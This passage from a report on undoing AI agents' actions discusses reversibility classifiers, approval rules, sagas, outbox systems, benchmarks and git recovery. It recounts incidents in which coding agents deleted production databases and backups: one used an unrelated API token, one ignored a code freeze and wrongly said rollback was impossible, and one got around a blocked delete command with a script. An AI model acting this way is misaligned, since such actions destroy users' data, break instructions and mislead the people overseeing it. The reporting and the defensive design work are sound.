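Restarting Chromium or Firefox with a new user profile lost even the text that the page had saved after every change. The researchers tested only two short drafts, twice each, and controlled Safari differently from the other browsers, so the results don't show that Safari itself caused the difference. They do show that no single reversibility class is correct for "close tab". If an agent closes the tab with Ines's half-written product description, she may be able to restore the text with a keyboard shortcut, or she may have to spend an afternoon rewriting it.

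A harness therefore has to check more than a tool's name. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier first assigns a call the class of the tool's broadest effect, then lowers it only if the details of the call match a narrow, safer form. It puts any tool it doesn't recognize in R4. These rules can still misclassify a call. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data.

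POLAR, the system from Kang and colleagues, sorts actions into five categories: those with an exact inverse, those with an inverse that works only under a stated condition, those that can be compensated for with some loss, those that permanently consume something, and those with an external side effect. Before the agent acts, POLAR also checks that condition against the current contents of the database. It gives each step a score between 0 and 1, with 0 for the last two categories. The sequence gets the lowest score of any step, so one irreversible step gives the whole sequence a score of 0.

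### How many tools are irreversible?

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use MCP (the Model Context Protocol), a standard way to connect tools to AI models. They drafted this registry with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, leaving two undecided for lack of evidence.

| Class in the registry | Tools in the registry | Tools Sufi rated | Same class | Higher class | Lower class |
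|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 333 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2, compensable | 18 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3, hard to recover | 39 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4, irreversible | 115 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 536 | 148 | 75 | 67 | 6 |

The registry rates 115 tools as irreversible, which is 21% of all the tools and 57% of those that change anything.

Sufi's ratings matched the registry for only 75 of the 148 tools, or 51%. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, where disagreement was common, but only a tenth of the R0 tools, where it was rare. Weighting each class by its size in the registry raises agreement to about 74%. Neither figure measures accuracy, because Sufi is a coauthor and gave 139 of the ratings by approving an AI's proposals in batches. At least one of those proposals was wrong because the AI overlooked that a browser search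 tool could write its results to a file.

The disagreement about restorable tools matters most for replacing interruption with undo, because an agent could use these tools freely if someone can reverse their effects. Sufi left only one of 31 in that class. Some differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. Careful people could disagree about both, since the answers depend on where the tool runs and what permissions its user has.

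MCP lets toolmakers label a tool as read-only, destructive or able to reach outside systems, but these labels aren't enough to determine whether its actions can be rolled back. When Waghmare and Sufi converted the labels into their classes for 481 tools, the result differed from the registry for 118. None of the tools came out as R2, because the labels can't express compensation. Using the labels instead of the registry would change whether the harness asks for approval for 61 tools. Of these, 20 would run without the approval that the registry requires, and 41 would need approval that the registry doesn't require.

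### How many actions are irreversible?

Anthropic had Claude assess a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its public API, which lets other companies' software use its models. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

This figure doesn't contradict the registry's 21%, because it is a share of calls and the 21% is a share of tools. If an agent has five tools and only the one that sends email is irreversible, 20% of its tools are irreversible. But if it reads files 90 times, edits them nine times and sends one email, only 1% of its calls are. The registry's ratings are also based on the broadest effect a tool can have, while Claude assessed particular calls in context. A tool that can overwrite any row in a database belongs in R4, but a call that uses it to correct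 one typo may be trivial to reverse.

Anthropic's estimate has limits. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where agents make many small file edits. An agent that answers customers would presumably send far more messages. Claude had only the context of each call, and some of the emails and payments may have been simulated. The data are from late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic expected agents to spread into other fields.

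A low rate per call can still mean a high risk per run. If each call has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, the chance of at least one irreversible action in 100 calls is

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

For Ines's session of sixty calls, it would be about 38%.

But the calls in a run are unlikely to be independent, because they serve the same task. Suppose every run has 100 calls. If one run in 50 is a mailing campaign in which 40 calls send emails, and the other runs do nothing irreversible, then 0.8% of calls are irreversible but only 2% of runs contain an irreversible call. If instead 80% of runs end with a single email to a client, and nothing else is irreversible, the rate per call is still 0.8%, but 80% of runs are affected. Anthropic couldn't link the calls from its API into sessions, so its data don't show which pattern is more realistic.

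The difference affects how much work approval would take. In the first pattern, hardly anyone would need to approve anything, but someone running a mailing campaign would get 40 requests and might stop reading them. In the second, most users would have to approve one email at the end of a run, when they would probably want to check the work anyway.

### Would asking by class mean fewer requests?

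Waghmare and Sufi tested this by replaying 2,158 recorded runs by agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and counting how often different rules would have stopped the agent for approval. The runs came from AgentDojo, which tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the data they read, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. One rule required approval for every change but never for a read. Their own guard required approval for actions in classes R2 to R4. Once the agent had read data, the guard also treated any action that could send data outside as R4, unless the destination was on an approved list.

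In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have made 1,904 requests and the simpler rule 1,895, so sorting actions by reversibility didn't reduce the number of requests. It led to four fewer in the office tasks but 13 more in the tasks that used the messaging service Slack. The two rules would have made the same number in the banking, travel, airline, retail and telecom tasks. Those agents mostly changed bookings, orders and accounts, so the guard could probably allow few changes as restorable.

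The guard did better in runs with an attack. The researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of the runs where an attack succeeded. The guard would have asked before all 29 of these actions, and the simpler rule before 18. The guard caught the other 11 only because it treated fetching a web page as a way to leak data. A third rule, which asked only about the most severe actions, would have cut requests in runs without an attack to 1,087 but caught only nine of the attacks.

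These results may not apply to coding agents, whose users have the most to gain from checkpoints. If most of an agent's changes are edits to private files, and the harness saves each file first, many actions that now need approval would become restorable. In one version of the replay, the harness saved files before the agent added text to them, but only one addition in the runs without an attack qualified, so saving files removed only one approval request. A replay also can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, or whether the person would have noticed that the action was wrong.

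Refusing irreversible actions can be worse than asking about them. In its main test, also on τ²-bench, POLAR blocked any change that lacked a sufficiently good inverse. This improved the average score in eight of 18 combinations of model and task type. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, but gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on retail tasks. The scores don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented, but they do show that blocking can lower performance when a task requires an action the agent can't undo, such as a retail customer's exchange or cancellation.

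## Can effects on outside services be held back or compensated?

Besides sending an agent's email at once or refusing to send it, a harness can use two methods that are decades older than AI agents. It can hold the email until the rest of the work has passed review, or send it and take a further action to compensate if the work turns out to be bad.

### The output commit problem

Programs that run across several machines often recover from a crash by returning to a checkpoint. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) uses the term "outside world" for everything that can't return with them. A printer can't take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine can't recover money it has paid out. If the machine pays out €100, crashes and returns to a checkpoint from before the withdrawal, it has no record of the payment.

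Before a program sends anything to the outside world, it has to make sure that a later crash cannot roll it back to a state from before the output. Researchers call this the output commit problem. A program can solve it by saving a new checkpoint, or a log from which it can rebuild its exact state, before releasing the output. Elnozahy and colleagues measure the overhead by how long the output waits and how much the extra saving slows the program.

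That wait can be short, because the program only has to finish saving. But Ines may also want to roll back a turn because the agent's work is bad, and saving more state can't prevent that. To avoid cases where she wants to roll back past a sent email, the harness has to hold each email until she has accepted the work that led to it.

### Delay and compensation

The simplest delays are saving a message as a draft and waiting a few seconds before sending it, as Outlook.com can do. A harness can also put every outgoing action in a queue, often called an outbox, and release the queue when the whole task has passed its checks. To commit, in this setting, means to make a group of changes final and release what is in the queue. To abort means to abandon the group. (This is different from a git commit.)

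Some actions can't be delayed. A flight may sell out, and the agent may need the booking's confirmation number for its next step. It then has to book immediately and compensate later if necessary.

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) describes a way to organize such compensation. A database transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. Long transactions hold on to parts of the database and delay shorter ones. The paper proposes splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, so that other users' transactions can run in between. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions make up for the part that ran.

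Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply this to AI agents. Each step T has a compensating step C. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order:

Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

A saga cancels its completed steps in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one. Its drawback is that other people can see and act on each step as soon as it finishes, even if the system later cancels it.

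Suppose Ines asks her agent to arrange a trip to a furniture fair. It books a hotel with free cancellation and a flight that costs €40 to cancel, then emails an exhibitor to confirm a meeting. Finally, it tries to rent a van for the samples, but none are available. Ines has said the trip is pointless without a van, so the agent has to cancel the trip.

| Step | With a saga | With an outbox for email and compensation for the rest |
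|---|---|---|
| T₁: book the hotel | C₁ cancels it for free | Same |
| T₂: book the flight | C₂ cancels it, and Ines loses €40 | Same |
| T₃: email the exhibitor | C₃ sends an apology, and the exhibitor has both emails | The system discards the email before anyone sees it |
| T₄: rent a van | Failed, so there is nothing to compensate | Same |

The agent could have avoided the whole loss by trying to rent the van first. A developer who writes a fixed booking program can put the steps in a sensible order, with the email last, and write the compensation for each. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so a developer can't anticipate every sequence.

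### Atomix, step by step

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, combine the two methods. For each tool, a developer writes an adapter of about 17 lines of code. The adapter states which resources the tool touches, whether its effect is reversible, and how to cancel it. Ines's trip would go as follows:

1. The agent books the hotel and the flight. Their adapters class them as reversible, the flight at a cost, so Atomix makes both bookings immediately and returns the real confirmation numbers.
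2. The agent calls the email tool. Atomix holds the message and replies that it is in a queue.
3. When every call has returned, the software that coordinates the agents seals the group, and nobody can add further actions to it.
4. Atomix waits for any earlier work on the same resources to finish, such as another agent's change to the same booking. If that work has changed something this agent relied on, Atomix aborts.
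5. A check supplied by the developer can still veto the group.
6. If nothing has gone wrong, Atomix commits, which makes the bookings final and sends the email. Otherwise it aborts, cancels the bookings in reverse order and discards the email.

Because the van rental fails, Atomix would abort. It would report the €40 fee as unresolved, so that a person knows the cancellation wasn't free.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the held emails in a workflow that had to abort for one of five reasons, including a failed tool, outdated information and a timeout. They ran 100 trials for each reason and counted the emails that were sent anyway.

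| Method | Emails sent despite the abort |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 of 500 |
| Saga | 400 of 500 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 200 of 500 |
| Atomix, with the email misclassified | 300 of 500 |
| Atomix, with the email classified correctly | 0 of 500 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails it should have sent. The saga's result was predictable, since no compensation can unsend an email. Two older methods matched Atomix's zero, but they needed 30 and 50 lines of code for each tool. The misclassified emails show that Atomix protects only actions that developers have labeled correctly.

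Atomix's advantage was less clear in ordinary recovery. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 customer-service tasks for an online shop and made 30% of its tool calls go wrong. It completed 17 of 30 tasks without duplicates or other leftovers when using Atomix, 16 when restoring a checkpoint and trying again, and at most two with a saga or any of the other methods. In a harder simulation with the same fault rate, four agents competed to change the same two orders. There, 65% of runs were clean with Atomix, 25% with checkpoints and 24% with sagas, though three other established methods reached 62% or 63%. The researchers chose the fault rate to stress the systems, so these figures don't predict everyday performance.

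### Holding back a whole task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds back an agent's file changes as well as its outgoing actions. The agent works on a shadow copy of the files that looks like the real workspace, while its messages wait in an outbox. At the end, the system checks the changes and messages together against the user's instructions, the agent's permissions and a set of safety rules, then either releases them all or discards them all.

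Checking the whole task can catch problems that no single action reveals. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarizes the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable, but the message could disclose the key. Cordon records which earlier results the agent used to produce each new one, so it can trace the message back to the log even if the summary changed the wording.

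Chen, Dong and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows with a harmful effect. An unprotected agent let the effect through in all 45. Methods modeled on existing defenses stopped it in 14 and noticed it too late in five, while Cordon stopped it in all 45. But the researchers built the workflows around the kinds of violation Cordon checks for, so the result is mainly evidence that the design works as intended.

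Neither system requires a person to review the queue, but a harness could easily add that step. Ines would come back from her coffee to find the new folders, the merged phone column and the unsent email, and could reject any of them before they affected anyone else. She would be approving or rejecting all the outgoing actions together at the end of the turn. For the email, this would meet the condition that restoring leaves no outside effect, provided Ines reads it and notices the false promise about Friday.

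### What does delay cost?

An agent can't hold back a message until the end of a task if it needs the reply to finish that task. For example, if it has to ask the fabric supplier for a price before it can update the shop's catalog, it can't wait until the catalog is finished to send the question. Atomix avoids this problem for bookings by making them immediately, but an email that needs a reply would need its own earlier commit.

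The wait also grows with the length of the task. In Ines's twelve-minute session, the customer would get the email a minute or two later. In a ten-hour run, a customer might wait until evening for an answer that the agent wrote in the morning, and longer if the reviewer has gone home. Chen, Dong and colleagues report that tasks took about a quarter less time with Cordon, but that figure excludes the time spent waiting for approval, which is likely to be the largest delay when a person reviews the queue.

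Delays can also spread to other agents. In one Atomix test, locking everything throughout a workflow made agents wait 112 milliseconds on average when they needed the same order, and 45 milliseconds even when they needed different ones. Atomix had no measurable wait in either case because it tracks each resource separately. However, an agent that hangs can still delay others that need the same resource until the system stops waiting for it.

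Even after a queue is approved, only part of it may be sent. If it contains two emails and the mail server fails after the first, Atomix records which one was sent. It can retry the second but can't recall the first. A crash during release is harder to handle because it can leave it unclear whether an email was sent. Cordon doesn't resend such an email unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. This avoids duplicates, but a person may have to check whether the email arrived.

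### Who writes the compensating action?

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to identify the tool that compensates for an action. The application developer can list pairs of tools, such as "book flight" and "cancel flight". A tool's developer can put the same information in its MCP description, where any agent that uses the tool can find it. If neither has done so, RAC uses a language model to choose a compensating tool. RAC also needs the right inputs for that tool, such as the confirmation number from the original booking, and can use the model to find those too.

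A tool's author probably knows best how to cancel its effects, and has to describe this only once. A model can handle tools that nobody has described, but it may choose the wrong tool for the cancellation or the wrong booking to cancel. SagaLLM relies on a model for both choices, and for the plan and the code that carries it out.

RAC logs every tool call. When one fails, it retries the call if the error seems temporary, then looks for an alternative tool. If that fails too, it compensates for all the completed calls in reverse order and adds a report to the agent's conversation.

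The report is useful because compensation doesn't correct the reasoning that led to the failure. Wang and colleagues had a language model analyze 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The model judged that restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35 runs, and that in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy the agents would have followed again. Wang and colleagues also note that agent frameworks often keep no record of the effects they have already released, and without one a system can't determine what to compensate for.

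Perera and colleagues tested RAC on a task in which an agent books flights for three people. The third booking always fails, so the agent has to cancel the first two. With the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one, and an ordinary agent in none. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, all three failed in every run. On two scheduling tasks in which machines broke down without warning, RAC succeeded in all 12 runs across the two models, and SagaLLM in four.

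The comparison with SagaLLM is uncertain because SagaLLM's published code didn't run and Perera and colleagues had to repair it. They also describe a test without the usual limits, in which SagaLLM replanned ten times and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. In a real booking system, each compensation could have been a cancellation with a fee.

### When compensation is missing or fails

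If RAC finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule so that harmless actions, such as printing text to the screen, wouldn't cause errors. But sending an email may have no compensating action either, in which case RAC would treat it the same way. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier is safer because it treats any tool it doesn't recognize as irreversible.

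A compensating action can also fail, for example because the airline's website is down or the cancellation deadline has passed. In RAC's published pseudocode, the rollback stops at the first compensation that fails and returns an error for the user. On Ines's trip, the system cancels the flight before the hotel, so if the flight cancellation failed, she would be left with both bookings. Atomix marks a failed compensation as unresolved and reports it to the operator. In either case, a person has to finish the rollback, possibly before the hotel's deadline for free cancellation.

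These systems are research prototypes, and none of the coding harnesses that researchers have surveyed offers compensation.

### Looking for an inverse before acting

POLAR, Kang and colleagues' system for scoring how reversible an action is, looks for a way to compensate for an action before allowing it. It works backward from the last proposed call, looking up what could reverse each one in a list that a person wrote for that field. It blocks the calls if it can't find a complete sequence of reversals or if the sequence scores below 0.80.

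A sequence that involves some loss, such as a cancellation fee, can still pass. The ones POLAR approved in the experiments scored 0.81 or 0.855. But in one run on airline tasks, for most of the decisions where POLAR found a possible sequence, none scored 0.80 or higher. On Ines's trip, POLAR might allow the flight, depending on how its list rated the fee. It would refuse the email, which scores 0, whereas Atomix would only hold it.

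POLAR never carries out the sequence it finds. Kang and colleagues describe the sequence as a hypothesis, "not proof that recovery will succeed". An airline could change its cancellation terms after someone wrote the list, and POLAR would keep approving bookings based on the old terms.

It's also unclear whether searching for an inverse helped. In one test on airline tasks, the researchers restricted POLAR to exact inverses, but the airline list contained none, so POLAR blocked nearly every change. The average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.087 higher than for an agent with no protection, compared with 0.080 higher when POLAR used the full list. The test used only Qwen3-8B, a small model that may have made so many bad changes that blocking almost all of them was an improvement. In the retail tasks, where gpt-oss-120B's score fell by more than half, POLAR blocked that model's attempts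 to return delivered items 150 times.

### Recovering when nobody knows what happened

All these methods depend on knowing whether an action took place. If the airline's reply gets lost, Ines's agent doesn't know whether it has a flight to cancel. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in this situation and measured their ability to recover separately from their ability to do a task.

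The researchers wrote 36 workflows for areas such as payments, databases and messaging, and reserved 12 for the main test. Each trial consisted of two runs with the same settings, one without a fault and one in which a service made the requested change but its confirmation never arrived. The recovery rate counts only trials in which the agent completed the task in the fault-free run, so tasks it couldn't do anyway don't lower the rate. A recovery counts as successful only if the final state is correct and no change happened twice.

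The main study used two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, in 2,880 pairs of runs. Sah and colleagues then repeated it with two stronger models.

| | Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task without a fault | 83.5% | 79.2% |
| Recovered by automatically trying again | 42.8% | 21.5% |
| Recovered by trying again with the same identifier | 53.5% | 33.2% |
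| Recovered when every service recognized the identifier | Not tested | 97.2% |

The more capable models recovered no better, perhaps because the retry was automatic and gave them little chance to check first. In the standard version, only three of the 12 workflows used a service that recognized repeated identifiers. When the researchers added this feature to all 12, the duplicates disappeared (last row), and the few remaining failures came from empty or invalid model output. Ines can't add the feature to her supplier's payment system, but she can choose services that already have it.

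Recovery also depended on when the fault occurred. On four workflows with several stages, the two more capable models recovered by trying again in 77% of trials if the fault came before any change, 43% if it came after the change was complete, and none if it came halfway through. Checking the service's state before trying again raised recovery to 75% for completed changes and 26% for half-finished ones. The check helped less with half-finished changes because the recovery method couldn't always fix the problems it found. In one workflow, an interrupted git command left a file that blocked every later attempt, and the recovery method had no step for removing it.

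The test covered only 12 workflows, so the percentages could change considerably in a larger one. The benefit of identifiers in the standard version wasn't statistically significant for either pair of models. Sah and colleagues also didn't test sagas or faults that occur during compensation, so their results don't show how often an agent that tries to cancel Ines's flight would succeed.

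## What if the agent destroys the backups?

Every recovery method described so far needs a saved copy or a log, which an agent may be able to delete. Claude Code and Gemini CLI both keep their checkpoints in the user's home directory, where a command running under that user's account can normally delete them. In August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, an agent mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. Wiping a home directory also deletes any checkpoints stored there.

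Backups on another company's servers aren't necessarily safer. The agent may hold, or find, a credential that lets it delete them.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its coding agent deleted its production database (the live one that customers depend on) on April 24, 2026, the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

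1. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in the code editor Cursor. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing.
2. It ran into a credential that didn't match, and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It looked for an API token, a code that lets a program act on an account, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses.
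4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the production database. The volume's backups went with it. The deletion took nine seconds.

The newest backup Crane could reach was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails as drivers arrived to collect cars. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

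But Railway then recovered the database. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that Crane confirmed the recovery on April 27. Railway keeps off-site copies of all its customers' data in case a data center fails, but Abdelwahab doesn't say whether Railway used one to recover the database.

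The two companies agree on the basic facts and differ on some important details.

| Point | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Where the token was | In a file unrelated to the task | On the user's computer |
| What the token allowed | Everything, because Railway offered no narrower kind | Everything in the account, though narrower kinds existed and the choice wasn't obvious |
| How the deletion ran | At once, without confirmation | At once, although the same deletion in Railway's dashboard could be canceled for 48 hours |
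| The volume's backups | Deleted with the volume | Made to "look unavailable" in the dashboard |

Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all backups. Railway has since added a delay before it deletes backups, which suggests that the agent's request deleted them rather than just hiding them. Crane is the only source for the staging task, the mismatched credential, the nine seconds and the age of the older backup, although Railway agrees that nobody had asked the agent to delete a database.

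Watching the agent would hardly have helped, since one request did all the damage. An approval prompt might have helped, but the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. Crane would have had to look up that string to learn that it referred to the production database.

By the time PocketOS got its data back after a weekend, rental companies had been using the three-month-old copy. PocketOS had to add any bookings they had entered there to the recovered database, but neither account explains how it did this.

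### A backup that only the provider could see

Two months earlier, Alexey Grigorev lost the database behind DataTalks.Club, a site with free programming courses. His *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes an evening of work with Claude Code and Terraform. Terraform is a program that creates and deletes cloud services and keeps a "state file" listing the ones it manages.

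Grigorev had a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform's list was therefore empty, so it started creating a second copy of everything. Grigorev noticed that it was creating far too much, stopped the agent, and asked it to remove only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied his old Terraform folder to the new laptop, and the agent unpacked it, which put the course platform on Terraform's list. The agent then suggested `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything on the list. Grigorev thought the list held only duplicates and let the agent run it.

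The command deleted the production database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and scores. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted it, also deleted the automatic nightly backups. Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS staff found a backup that he couldn't see from his account. They used it to restore the database 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

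This case counts against relying on a person to watch the agent. Grigorev was at the computer and had already interrupted the agent successfully that evening. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said that he saw the destroy command and agreed to it because deleting the duplicates one at a time seemed tedious. He had missed a change to one file several minutes earlier.

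In both cases a copy survived, but only the provider's staff could restore it, and neither customer knew beforehand that the staff would do so. Crane was still waiting for an answer after 30 hours, even though he had publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. A customer with a smaller audience might wait longer.

### When the agent is wrong about recovery

An agent can also wrongly report that it has destroyed the backups. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service that builds and runs software from written requests, when its agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. This happened during a "code freeze" in which Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and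 it worked, according to his post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025).

The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. Lemkin could have checked this quickly, but he asked the agent instead. He later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged its answer.

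An agent may have little information about the recovery features of the product it runs in, because the harness and the hosting service provide them. It could just as easily make the opposite error and assure Ines that her customer table has a nightly backup when nobody switched one on. She would be wise to check with the hosting company before the agent starts.

### What git can and can't bring back

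Many programmers rely on git as their backup, but an agent with command-line access can use git to destroy work. Some git commands discard uncommitted changes, and others rewrite history by replacing or dropping commits.

| Command | What it removes | What git may still recover |
|---|---|---|
| `git restore` or `git checkout --` with a file name | Recent edits to that file | None of those edits |
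| `git reset --hard` | All uncommitted edits to files that git tracks | Contents that someone had saved with `git add`, but without their file names |
| `git clean -fd` | New files and folders that git doesn't track yet | Nothing |
| `git commit --amend`, `git rebase`, or `git reset --hard` with an older commit | Commits from the branch's history | The old commits, through the reflog |
| `git push --force` | Commits from the shared branch on a server | The old commits, from any computer that still has them |
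| Deleting the `.git` folder | The whole local repository | Nothing, unless another copy exists |

The reflog is git's record of the commits that each branch has pointed to. If an agent combines five of Ines's commits into one, she can type `git reflog`, find the last of the five, and start a new branch from it. By default, git keeps entries for abandoned commits for at least 30 days, and other entries for 90.

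The reflog lists commits, so it can't recover an hour of typing that Ines hadn't committed when the agent ran `git reset --hard`. A colleague who downloads the project gets the commits but not the reflog. An agent trying to free up disk space can also clear the reflog and permanently delete the commits it pointed to.

A hidden repository, like the ones that Cline and OpenDev use, may still have the uncommitted work if the harness took a snapshot in time. But an agent that deletes files directly can destroy any repository it can reach. In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had asked the agent to make fixes in a separate test copy and leave the originals alone. The test copy contained 614 folders that were pointers to the original files. When the agent cleaned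 up the test copy, it followed the pointers and deleted the originals, including the contents and history that git had stored. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files.

TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that this story comes from a Reddit post that is no longer online. The failure it describes is plausible, because a repository normally sits in the same folder as the files it protects. Regularly pushing commits to a server would have kept a second copy out of the script's reach.

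The backup company HYCU counted more than 30 ways to destroy a Git repository and attributes five of them specifically to AI agents (Smith, 2026, *HYCU Found 30+ Ways to Destroy a Git Repo*). HYCU sells protection against such losses, so it has an interest in finding many.

### Mistake or intent?

An agent might delete a backup because it misunderstands what a command will do, or it might do so deliberately so that nobody can reverse its work. The known cases look like mistakes.

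The PocketOS agent meant to delete a volume, but it wrote afterward that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. At DataTalks.Club, AWS removed the backups automatically along with the database. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 was using Prisma, a tool that manages database structure. Prisma needs a scratch database that it can empty, and the agent gave it the address of the live one. Antipov reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026) that this reset all 22 tables of a personal website, and that backups restored only part of the data. Within minutes, the agent told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. The agent in the September case also reported the damage, which makes it unlikely that it was trying to prevent a rollback.

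Replit's agent is harder to judge. Lemkin accused it of lying, but its false statement about rollback could equally have been a guess. It did break an instruction by ignoring the code freeze, though nothing suggests it was trying to stop him from recovering the data.

Agents' own explanations are weak evidence of why they acted. Crane presents his agent's written "confession" as such an account, but a model asked for a reason can produce a convincing one whether or not it describes the actual cause. Public reports are also skewed toward failures that users notice and agents admit. If an agent had quietly damaged a backup that nobody has needed yet, nobody would have reported it.

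News reports can be wrong about the agent's role too. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted an entire finished season of a reality show. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker. These are enough to show that such accidents happen repeatedly, but they can't show how often they happen per task.

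Some behavior falls between a mistake and sabotage. Grigorev mentions a post he saw about a user who had blocked the standard command for deleting folders. The agent, OpenAI's Codex, wrote a short program that did the same thing. If the story is accurate, the agent was trying to finish its task rather than sabotage anything, but it still got around the protection.

### Which defenses stop what?

| Defense | What it stops | What gets past it |
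|---|---|---|
| Backups under separate credentials | Deletion by an agent using its normal access | An agent that finds the other credential |
| Copies that nobody can alter for a set period | Deletion or overwriting, even by an administrator | Errors that were already in the data when it was copied |
| Delayed deletion | Any deletion that someone notices in time | Overwritten data, and deletions noticed too late |
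| Deletion protection | A single mistaken delete command | An agent that switches the protection off first |
| Restore tests | Relying on a backup that doesn't work | Every kind of deletion |

Separate credentials address the central problem most directly, provided the agent can't reach them. The PocketOS token was unrelated to the agent's task, but it was on the same computer. Grigorev now exports a nightly backup to storage independent of both the database and Terraform. But he kept everything in one AWS account, so an agent with full access to it could presumably delete the exports too.

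He also turned on versioning, which keeps the earlier version of a file when someone deletes or replaces it. This helps with accidents, but anyone with enough access can delete the old versions too. Some storage services, including Amazon's, can lock backups so that even the account's owner can't delete them before a chosen date. This is the best protection in the table against an agent determined to remove a backup. But until that date, Ines would have to keep paying for copies she no longer wants, and she couldn't erase a customer's details from them on request.

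Delayed deletion has to cover every route to the data. Railway already had a 48-hour delay in its dashboard when PocketOS lost its database, but the agent sent its request through the API, where deletion was immediate. Abdelwahab writes that all deletions now wait 48 hours. That would have been enough time for Crane, who noticed almost at once, but it is short for a small office. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the delay ends at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone is back at work.

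Deletion protection prevents a database from being deleted until someone changes a setting. Grigorev turned it on in both Terraform and AWS, and acknowledges that a command can turn it off. Neither deletion protection nor delayed deletion would have helped in the July case, because Prisma emptied and rebuilt the tables without deleting the database.

A restore test is the only way to find out that a backup has failed, as TV4's did, before it is needed. Every night, Grigorev's system builds a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and counts the rows in one table. It then switches the database off and keeps it as a spare until the next night. The count shows that the backup is readable, but it wouldn't reveal that an agent had overwritten half the phone numbers.

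Grigorev told Rootly that for serious work he would go further and give the agent no access to the production database. This works well for writing and testing software, but Ines asked her agent to change the real customer table, so it needs some access. She could let it edit rows but not manage backups, and have the hosting company copy the database every night to a second account whose password isn't on her computer. If the agent then destroyed everything it could reach, she would lose at most a day of orders. She might not discover the merged phone columns for weeks, so the second account would also have to keep copies from before the change.

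## How do markets and card networks reverse automated transactions?

A backup in a second account can restore Ines's records, but not money she has paid or shares she has sold. Those now belong to someone else, and reversing the transaction means taking them away from that person. Stock exchanges and card networks handle huge numbers of automated transactions and have detailed rules for reversing some of them.

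### When can an exchange cancel a trade?

US exchanges can cancel a trade that is "clearly erroneous". Nasdaq (2022) defines this as an obvious error in a term such as the price, the number of shares or the identity of the security. The process is quick:

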